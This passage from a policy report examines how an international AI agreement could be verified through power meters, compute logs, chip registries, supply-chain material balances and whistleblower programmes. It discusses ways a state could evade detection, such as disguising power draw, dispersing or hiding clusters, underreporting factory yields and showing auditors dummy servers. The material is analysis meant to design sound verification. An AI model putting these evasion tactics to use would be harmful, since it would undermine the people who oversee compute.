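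Scher and Thiergart were less hopeful about the power swings they described, and thought an operator could probably disguise them with little loss of performance. Because the data centre results are simulated, a test at a real facility would help to settle how expensive evasion is. The results also depend on the assumption that the chips train in step. New methods of distributed training could weaken the signal, and enough energy storage between the chips and the meter could remove it.

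### Audited compute disclosures

Power readings are more useful when the verifier has detailed records to compare them with, such as the computing logs that Dean and Larsen want AI companies to keep. In their proposal, which the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, each log entry would give a job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user. The company would sort the jobs by purpose, estimate how much computing capacity was idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

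Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor would have to look for hidden computing as well as check the published split. The error of about 6% mentioned earlier is projected, not measured. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly because they considered it urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

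Power meters could check the idle entry in these accounts particularly well. In the proposal's example, 7% of the company's computing is idle, which includes spare chips, downtime and racks that have not yet entered service. A company could hide work by reporting busy chips as idle. Suppose 7,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are secretly working, and each draws one kilowatt more than it would at rest. Meters on those racks would clearly show the extra 7 MW. At the site's main connection, the increase could be mistaken for extra cooling in hot weather. If the computing equipment draws 125 MW, a rise in cooling power from 20% to 26% of that amount adds 7.5 MW.

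### Innocent look-alikes

Many buildings that resemble AI data centres, or use as much power, have nothing to do with training. A warehouse can look like a data hall from above, but it has loading bays where a data hall would have generators and cooling equipment. Ordinary data centres are harder to rule out. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 very large US sites with an average capacity of 40 MW. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the average site could power about 27,000 AI chips, but these sites also run online shops, data storage and other everyday services.

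Like AI data centres, cryptocurrency mines are full of chips and can need tens of megawatts of power and a lot of cooling, so grid data and infrared images might not distinguish the two. A fast power meter inside the site probably could, because mining chips work independently and don't need to pause together every second.

Scientific computing is more likely to resemble training in the power record because many simulations advance in steps, with the processors stopping to exchange results after each one. Kimpson and colleagues' facility-level program detects a repeating cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. Even the circuits that manage a chip's power can produce a slow oscillation.

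The single-chip monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the H200 ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. This was correct, because the monitor tests only whether the work matches the declaration. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts the verifier to investigate but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to depart from it.

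### Dispersed and concealed sites

A cluster large enough to matter can still be hard to detect. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example of a 90-day training run would need about 15 MW at the Colossus ratio. The Federation of American Scientists focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and lack distinctive equipment outside. National electricity statistics would not help much either, since 15 MW is less than 0.1% of the combined capacity of the 403 US sites.

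A prover could make the search harder by dividing the chips among several buildings. If it split the same cluster equally among five, each would need only 3 MW. The prover could also put the chillers indoors, or choose a site next to a factory or power station, where its heat and electrical equipment could be hard to distinguish from the neighbour's. The waste heat would still have to leave the building, but the verifier would need some reason to look there.

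A verifier cannot use meters to find a small or well-concealed cluster, because it can install them only at sites it already knows about. It would probably do better to start with records of where the chips went.

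## What supply-chain records can account for

A verifier that cannot see a hidden cluster can still work out whether enough chips are missing to fill one. The calculation is called a material balance, and nuclear inspectors use the same idea to account for uranium and plutonium. For AI chips it is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips retired − chips located at declared sites

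*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. The verifier could locate each chip once and then make sure it stayed under monitoring.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that manufacturers have made 5,000,000 chips, owners have retired 500,000, and inspectors have located 4,460,000 at declared sites. That leaves 40,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for four clusters of the size in the earlier 90-day example.

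### Small errors in a large stock

None of those three figures would be exact. Suppose the typical error is 1% in the number made, 4% in the number retired and 0.5% in the number located. In chips, the errors are 50,000, 20,000 and about 22,000. If they are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(50,000² + 20,000² + 22,000²) ≈ 58,000

The balance is therefore 40,000 chips, give or take 58,000. There could be anywhere from zero to nine hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each, and a balance of zero would hardly be more reassuring. To reduce the error to the size of one cluster, the verifier would have to keep it within 0.2% of the number of chips made.

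The actual stock is bigger. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to an NVIDIA H100. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A cluster of 10,000 would be 0.05% of that. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the same percentage error covers more hardware every year.

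### Why honest books may not balance

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its worldwide chip total was about 1 million H100-equivalents too high, an error of around 5%. According to its *Changelog* (2026), the researchers had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. The error was as large as 100 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

Timing causes even larger gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips then have to reach their final owner, who may need weeks or months to install them. If this takes three months in total, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million were probably in warehouses, in transit or on half-built racks, none of which is suspicious.

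Joint ownership could also cause innocent discrepancies, because two partners in a data centre might both declare its chips, or each might leave the declaration to the other. Converting chips into a common unit adds uncertainty. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B chip range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so two analysts who agree on the number of chips could disagree by 43% on the chips' computing power. Spares, stolen chips and mistyped serial numbers would also cause discrepancies.

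The age of a discrepancy may be more informative than its size. A chip sold in March should turn up at a declared site by the autumn, but a diverted chip will still be missing a year later. A verifier could therefore allow time for recent discrepancies to be resolved and investigate the old ones.

### Where the records come from

A verifier could compare records from several points in the supply chain:

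| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories, known as fabs | How many working chips came off the line | The factory reports how many were faulty |
| Memory and packaging suppliers | The most chips that anyone could have finished | One supplier may serve several kinds of chip |
| Server makers | Which buyer received which serial numbers | The buyer may be a front company |
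| Customs | The value and stated destination of shipments | Categories are broad, and domestic sales leave no trace |
| Resale market | Who bought chips from their first owner | Many dealers are informal |
| Company accounts and lenders | Revenue, and chips that secure a loan | Prices vary, so money converts poorly into chips |

The early stages are the easiest to monitor because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Memory records provide a check on a chip manufacturer's own production records. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory, a manufacturer that received eight million stacks cannot have finished more than a million chips.

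Outsiders without access to these records have to estimate chip counts, and their errors are large. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2 to 3 million. Early in 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used packaging capacity to predict that Amazon would receive 1.1 to 1.4 million of them that year; the paper now estimates about 2 million. Estimates based on revenue are no more precise. AMD earned about $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, and its main model sold for $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it could have sold anywhere from 333,000 to 500,000 chips.

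Customs data can reveal a problem without showing how many chips are involved. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years before. That category is so broad that the figures reveal little about which machines were shipped. Comparing the records of both trading countries is more informative. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the pattern as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, since two customs services can classify the same goods differently.

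### A registry and a chain of custody

A registry would replace these estimates with a list of every chip and its serial number, owner and location. A chain of custody would add a record of each handover, from factory to retirement. Inspectors could then use the material balance to identify missing chips by serial number as well as count them, and ask the last recorded holder of each one where it went.

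No such international registry exists. The most detailed proposal is in the stricter draft treaty mentioned earlier, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move all such groups into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. States would update it at least every 90 days.

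Owners could keep their chips but would need permission to move them. A state would give the treaty's technical body at least 14 days' notice of a transfer, and inspectors could watch it. The technical body could also demand custody records. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Without that rule, a prover could report chips as scrapped and then repair them.

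Monitoring of new chips would start at the factories that make processors and memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between members would normally go ahead, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused.

The draft deliberately lets hobbyists and small firms keep up to 16 H100-equivalents each without declaring them. A prover would need at least 625 such sets to collect 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the draft forbids pooling them. Scher and colleagues expect few unregistered chips to remain once states have registered the larger clusters, but their draft calls for only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of those chips.

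### Chips sold before the registry

A registry that began with newly made chips would miss the millions already sold. Those chips will make up a shrinking share of total computing capacity, which is growing so fast that, according to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would account for a large majority of it even if no chip ever wore out. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 old chips can do the same work however many new ones exist elsewhere.

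Scher and colleagues propose reconstructing the existing stock of chips from several years of sales records held by chip designers, distributors and server makers. National authorities would see the complete records and compare them with what owners had reported, while foreign inspectors might see only samples. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. They rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size the treaty covers.

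Their timetable starts with the largest sites:

| Deadline | Clusters to register | Time one cluster at the bottom of the range needs to reach the draft's training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | 2 years |

Most chips are in a few large facilities, so the register would cover most of the stock almost immediately. Smaller clusters are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their two-year timetable for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120-day deadline in their treaty text. Until registration is complete, a prover could hide unregistered chips.

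Supply-chain records can be less precise in the reference case, because a violation would need thousands of chips. Under the stricter draft, 100 hidden H100s could exceed the limit in four months. They would be 0.0005% of the stock at the end of 2025, far too few to show up in any estimate of the total.

### What export enforcement has found

US export controls offer a practical test of how well records track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power.

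Epoch AI estimated total diversion in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which described nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or missing. The researchers adjusted this figure for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion had been detected. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, and gave a median of about 700,000. Both estimates depend heavily on guesses, and the assumed detection rate, with a middle value of 25%, comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

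The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's median for the same year is 169,000. Epoch borrowed part of its model from CNAS, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

In the reference case, a chip's presence in China would not matter as long as China declared it. The smuggling estimates are relevant because they show how many chips can end up somewhere other than where the seller's records put them.

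By 1 December 2026, five US cases over the alleged diversion of Nvidia equipment to China had named 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The cases had led to guilty pleas and judgments, but one ruling excluded key evidence, and many of the allegations remain unproven. In one case, prosecutors allege that auditors were shown dummy servers in place of real ones already sent to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Another case, in the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, concerns an alleged plan to ship chips through Thailand.

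Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August, alleging that 74 of 130 servers had entered China. The accused reportedly include NVIDIA employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). A registry would rely on suppliers' staff to enter accurate information, so it would need checks on those staff too.

Chips can be diverted even when their paperwork is in order. In a Los Angeles case, the documents listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left the United States. Because such records show only what the seller and buyer declared, establishing where a chip is requires a physical check. The check also has to test the hardware, since a label or a full rack is weak evidence that the declared chips are there. An inspector could switch on a random sample of servers and have each chip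 produce a signed report, or use the location checks described earlier.

Physical counts can also reveal a gap that no single document shows. Epoch AI cites press reports that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. This material balance for one firm leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. It does not show where they went, and Epoch's model allows that none may have been diverted.

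Searches of public records find much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume and calls for checks on buyers after the sale.

Governments are moving towards closer oversight of chip exports. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips into the country. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department said that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

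An AI agreement could do better than export controls because both states would have promised to open their records. In China today, reselling the restricted chips is legal, and US investigators get little help. But under an agreement, the potential cheat is a government, which, unlike smugglers, could order its customs service and companies to falsify their records together.

### Chips made outside the registry

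Foreign sales and customs records cannot account for chips that a state makes and uses at home. China is the main example. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also used imported processors and memory. Even so, the difference of 600,000 chips is far larger than any cluster a verifier would be looking for.

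Huawei's output is small by world standards, but a small fraction of it could still supply a hidden cluster. *Geopolitics of AI* includes a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. You et al. convert Huawei's 2025 output to about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and 2% of that would be enough for a cluster of 10,000.

A factory could hide working chips by underreporting its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose it makes a million chips and reports that 60% work when the true figure is 62%. The extra 20,000 working chips would be missing from every later record, and the material balance would still be zero. The verifier would need inspectors at the factory to witness the tests and see the faulty chips destroyed.

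Memory exporters' records provide a partial outside check on Huawei's chip production. While Huawei depends on imported memory, those records put an upper limit on how many chips it could have finished. Epoch expects Huawei's computing output to fall to around 1% of NVIDIA's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The check would weaken as Chinese companies made more memory of their own.

Scher and colleagues judge that the supply chain would be hard to copy unnoticed, so a secret factory seems less likely than a false report from a known one. To detect undeclared production at a known factory, the verifier might have to rely on an engineer who had seen the real yield figures and was willing to report them.

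## What insiders can report

Insiders can report any kind of violation in the reference case, not just false yield figures, because every large violation needs people to plan it and carry it out.

Insiders can also report tampering with the other evidence streams. To defeat attestation, a state might need staff to find flaws in a chip, alter chips by hand or slip a changed design into a factory. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a company would normally know of a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and engineers test the chips for anomalies.

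Whether any of these people would speak is much harder to predict. Nobody can measure a person's willingness to report their own government the way engineers can measure a power meter's error in a laboratory. That willingness depends on what the person knows, where their loyalties lie and what might happen to them and their family.

### Who would know

Each kind of violation would have different witnesses. The table condenses a longer list by Baker and colleagues.

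| Violation | People likely to know of it |
|---|---|
| A declared training run that breaks the rules, or that the prover describes falsely | Researchers and engineers on the run; managers and officials who ordered it |
| Secret use of a known cluster | The same groups; staff who operate the cluster; people on lawful projects that the prover altered as cover |
| A hidden cluster | Researchers and officials; builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips and power; finance, purchasing and legal staff |
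| Tampering with chips or monitors | Hardware security researchers; data centre technicians; chip designers and factory staff |

A hidden cluster would involve the widest range of people, which is useful because power meters and attestation cannot monitor it. Trying to conceal the cluster could add witnesses. Dividing the chips among five buildings would require more builders and maintenance workers. Putting a data centre under water would hide it from satellites, but the prover might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres.

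Most of these people would see only part of the violation. An electrician might know that a hall draws 15 MW but not what its computers are doing. A researcher might know the size of a training run but not what the government had declared.

Specialists in attacking hardware are few enough that a verifier might be able to approach many of them individually. Two academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed in 2024 estimated that there were 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States, including graduate students, and at least 200 in Europe.

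### How a programme would work

A government that wanted to silence its engineers could watch them on camera or tamper with their computers, so an encrypted website might not protect them. Baker and colleagues instead propose routine visits in person, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sets up and secures a building near the prover's offices.
2. The prover regularly sends relevant employees there. Attending is routine and every visit lasts the same time, so neither reveals who has reported something.
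3. The verifier speaks to each employee in private, using questions that both sides have agreed. The employee may describe a suspected violation and suggest what to investigate, but may not hand over models, data or code.
4. The employee reads the parts of the employer's declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen. The verifier takes only a hash, to confirm that this is the same declaration it received.
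5. The verifier investigates any report by other means, and pays a reward only if it can confirm the allegation independently.
6. The whistleblower and their family can apply for asylum abroad.

Because of the fourth step, an employee can expose a violation without knowing there was one. An engineer who spent March on a large training run would only need to notice that the declaration describes the cluster as idle that month. The agreed questions also protect the prover, since it can ask its staff afterwards whether the verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

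The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, too many for everyone to visit in person, so only the most relevant could. Others might use anonymous online channels if nobody was watching them closely. The prover might also leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. To detect this, the verifier could check publication records, test whether visitors have the knowledge their job requires, and compare the size of the group with what such a project normally needs.

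Scher and colleagues would write protection for whistleblowers into the treaty. Their draft covers employees, suppliers, contractors, public officials and relatives at risk. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report, and treats retaliation as a violation of the treaty. They are more cautious about financial rewards, because a state may object to a rival paying its citizens to betray it.

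Asylum could be just as contentious. A 1949 US law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Those laws let the United States admit experts from a rival or former rival, whereas under the reference case each state would have to accept in advance that its own AI researchers could find asylum in the other, and might take valuable secrets with them. Scher and colleagues add that refugee law may need amending to cover AI whistleblowers.

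### Interviews and national intelligence

Interviews can reveal a violation even when no whistleblower comes forward, because staff may expose it by accident. For example, two engineers might give incompatible accounts of what a cluster was doing in March. However, staff can rehearse their answers. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

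The draft treaty would have the United States and China interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields and track their employment. It would also place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewer. Such supervision conflicts with the private visits that Baker and colleagues propose, because few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

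Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computer networks without the prover's consent. These methods might reach a military site that no foreign inspector could visit. Their main disadvantage is that other states would find the evidence harder to check, particularly if the agency will not say how it obtained the information. Baker and colleagues expect national agencies to do this work because an international body with spying powers would create new risks for its members.

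The boundary between whistleblowing and espionage depends partly on what the prover has agreed to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classifies whistleblowers as a source that a state can use without the other side's permission. But the routine visits need the prover's cooperation. Without those visits, an engineer with evidence of a violation would have to contact a foreign government secretly, which the prover would probably treat as spying.

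### How insider reporting has worked elsewhere

Financial regulators have the clearest figures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information helps bring about. It awarded about $600 million in 2023, which implies penalties of $2 billion to $6 billion. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20%.

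These sums suggest that insiders will report powerful institutions when the law protects them and the reward is large. We can't estimate a detection probability from the sums, because nobody knows how many frauds went unreported. The comparison also overstates how likely insiders are to report violations of an AI agreement, because a whistleblower in the reference case may have to report their own government to a foreign one, while an SEC whistleblower reports a company to their own government.

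Nuclear safeguards are a closer match, though most of the evidence concerns intelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, satellite images and documents from states helped the IAEA address Iran's undeclared enrichment. Intelligence also led the agency to call for a special inspection in North Korea over undeclared plutonium production. Governments supplied the information in both cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments, so they cannot show how well a formal whistleblower programme would work.

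Some AI researchers have taken personal risks to speak publicly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of company shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

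An insider's departure can also influence politics. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, in September 2026, people familiar with negotiations over a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation. A public warning of this kind requires much less of the listener than an allegation about a particular cluster, which a verifier would have to confirm.

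### Legal protection in late 2026

The United States has no single whistleblower law. As Sayidali and colleagues explained in August, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and other federal laws generally protect private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI staff don't involve breaking the law.

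California's AI safety law, SB 53, goes further, but it protects safety disclosures only when the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection.

Congress has been considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide almost the same protections and extend them to contractors. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate version had passed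 only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

Other proposals could weaken existing protection. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower rules survived.

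The European Union has a more uniform system. Its AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, according to Scher and colleagues. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that the EU's AI Office also has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to follow up such reports by demanding documents, evaluating models and fining the providers of general-purpose AI models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of human control.

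Ordinary US whistleblower laws are more likely to protect employees who report illegal activity, so an agreement would close one gap in that protection if it led the US to make undeclared training illegal. But these laws mainly cover reports to domestic authorities. An employee who took the same evidence to a foreign verifier could be prosecuted for revealing secrets, so the agreement would also need to make those reports lawful.

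### How automation affects the number of witnesses

Developers of earlier frontier models often published long lists of contributors. Baker and colleagues and Scher and colleagues counted the names.

| Model | Year | Listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 287 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 2023 | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 529 or 559, depending on the count |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 199 |
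| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 177 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 470 |

Companies define "contributor" differently, and contributor lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as data centre builders and suppliers' staff. The lists also include people a secret project could do without. Only 85 of the GPT-4 contributors were "core contributors". In 2025, David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

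These lists are a poor guide to how many people a future violation would need, since AI systems can take over much of the programming and research. With fewer people involved, detection could become much less likely. If n people know of a violation and each has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for sampling records. The values of p below are invented.

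| People who know | Chance of a report if p is 1% | Chance of a report if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

A prover that needs only 30 people can also choose the most loyal ones and watch them closely. Automation could therefore reduce both n and p, cutting the chance of a report from 95% to 3%. Even then, the formula probably overstates the chance, because people's decisions are not independent and one harsh punishment could deter everybody at once.

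Even if AI systems do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including senior managers, data centre workers and staff who oversee the AI. There might then be more people who could tell the verifier about a hidden building than about the true purpose of a declared training run.

They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but the people involved would be potential witnesses.

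### False, mistaken and planted reports

An employee might invent a violation to earn a reward or to harm an employer. Paying only for confirmed reports reduces the first motive but does little about the second. Employees are also likely to make honest mistakes when each team sees only its own work. An engineer might report a large training run as secret when the prover had declared it under another name. Showing the engineer the relevant part of the declaration could clear up many such cases immediately.

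Governments could misuse the programme as well. A prover might send a loyal employee to tell a convincing story about an empty warehouse, so that the verifier wastes an inspection and trusts the next informant less. The draft treaty allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, so a few false leads could use up a significant share of them. A verifier could also invent an anonymous informant as a pretext for entering a site that its intelligence agencies want to see.

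Second-hand reports can make a case look stronger than it is. If five employees repeat what one colleague told them, the verifier still has only one witness. A similar problem contributed to the US intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, when analysts relied on a source they had not questioned themselves. The verifier should ask how each person learned what they report, and seek details that can be checked against other evidence. For example, if a technician names a particular hall and week, the verifier can compare that account with the power records.

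### What silence means

A lack of reports is reassuring only if someone would probably have reported a violation. In the example above, if 300 people knew of a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the verifier would receive no reports 5% of the time. With 30 people and a 0.1% chance, it would receive none 97% of the time. There would usually be no reports about a compliant prover either, so in the second case the verifier would learn almost nothing from a year without reports.

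The verifier wouldn't know which case it was in, but the visits might give it some clues. Across thousands of conversations, somebody in an honest and reasonably open organisation should mention a wrong chip count or a mislabelled job. If nobody ever reports even a small error, staff may be afraid or following a script. Inspectors can test a power monitor by running undeclared work, but testing this programme directly would be difficult, because a prover that agreed to plant an error in its declaration could tell its staff to report it.

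Insiders' silence is especially hard to interpret in an authoritarian state, which can restrict travel, question people after their visits and punish their relatives. Baker and colleagues accept that secrecy and loyalty might be enough to make every accomplice lie. Democracies also run secret programmes with small, carefully vetted teams, but an engineer there is more likely to be able to turn to a free press and independent courts.

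This could make the programme lopsided in the reference case. If American engineers can speak more freely than Chinese engineers, their silence is better evidence of compliance, so China would get more assurance from a year without reports than the United States would. The United States might then ask for more technical monitoring in China than it would accept at home, and China would have little reason to agree.

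## When two streams of evidence are really independent

Technical monitoring can make up for insiders' silence only if it still works when they are silent. A state that can intimidate its engineers may also be able to falsify its electricity and customs records, and the verifier would then lose several streams of evidence at once. The value of combining streams therefore depends on how likely they are to fail together.

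### What independence means

Two streams are independent if, once we fix whether there is a violation, learning the result of one tells us nothing more about the result of the other. Statisticians call this conditional independence. For streams A and B, it means that

P(both flag | violation) = P(A flags | violation) × P(B flags | violation)

where P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given". The same equation must hold given compliance, or the streams will tend to raise false alarms together.

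Without that condition, two good streams would look linked. In the earlier example, power monitoring flagged 28 of 200 clusters, including nine of the ten in violation. Suppose that attestation also flags 90% of violators and 10% of compliant clusters, and that within each group its flags are independent of the power monitoring. It would flag 14% of all clusters but about 36% of those 28, because violators are more common among them. Among the violators alone, it would flag 90% whether or not power monitoring had flagged them.

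Two streams of evidence may not be independent even if they use different technologies or come from different organisations. An energy reading and an attestation report measure different things, but if circuits inside the same chip produce both, one alteration to the chip could falsify both. A meter outside the chip, like the one in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, avoids that problem. Similarly, Epoch AI and CNAS are separate organisations, but their estimates of chip smuggling share part of a model.

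Agreement is also a poor test of independence, because two independent streams that are each right 95% of the time will agree in about 90% of cases. Shared mistakes are a better test. If each stream misses 5% of violations and the two are independent, both should miss the same violation only 0.25% of the time. If both miss the same 3% of violations, something probably links them.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

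Suppose that three streams each miss 20% of violations. If they are independent, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of violations. Now add a 5% chance that a single cause disables all three. The share that they all miss becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008) ≈ 5.8%

which is seven times as high. This is a common-cause failure: one event or weakness that disables or corrupts several streams at once. Most of the 5.8% comes from the shared cause, so adding more streams with the same weakness barely helps. The numbers below are all invented.

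| Streams | Violations that every stream misses |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.8% |
| Three, with a 5% chance of a shared failure | 5.8% |
| Six, all exposed to the same 5% chance | 5.0% |
| Three exposed, plus one unexposed stream that misses half of all violations | 2.9% |
| Three, with the chance of a shared failure cut to 1% | 1.8% |

One mediocre stream without the shared weakness is worth more here than three better streams that have it.

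### Redundancy and coverage

Redundancy means that several streams could detect the same violation, while coverage means that every possible violation is detectable by at least one stream. Attestation, power meters, network taps and inspectors at declared data centres could each detect secret training there, but none of them would reveal a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms, with one for each of the four claims that the verifier has to establish, so three layers would provide three checks on every claim. A whistleblower programme can be a layer by itself, because insiders can report on all four. By "similar", they mean that the mechanisms rest on similar assumptions, so a false assumption should disable one layer and leave the others working.

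"Verifying International Agreements on AI" describes its six layers as "largely independent". Nobody has measured this, and some of the layers share assumptions. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on the same people revealing something, deliberately or by accident. Network taps and power sensors may need the same kind of trusted cluster to analyse their data, and both have to resist tampering in a building that the prover owns.

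Redundant checks on one way of cheating also do little if the prover can cheat another way. In the earlier invented example, the prover built a hidden cluster because the verifier had only a 30% chance of finding it. Another device at the known clusters would not change that chance, but an independent insider programme with its own 30% chance of exposing the hidden cluster would raise it to 51%.

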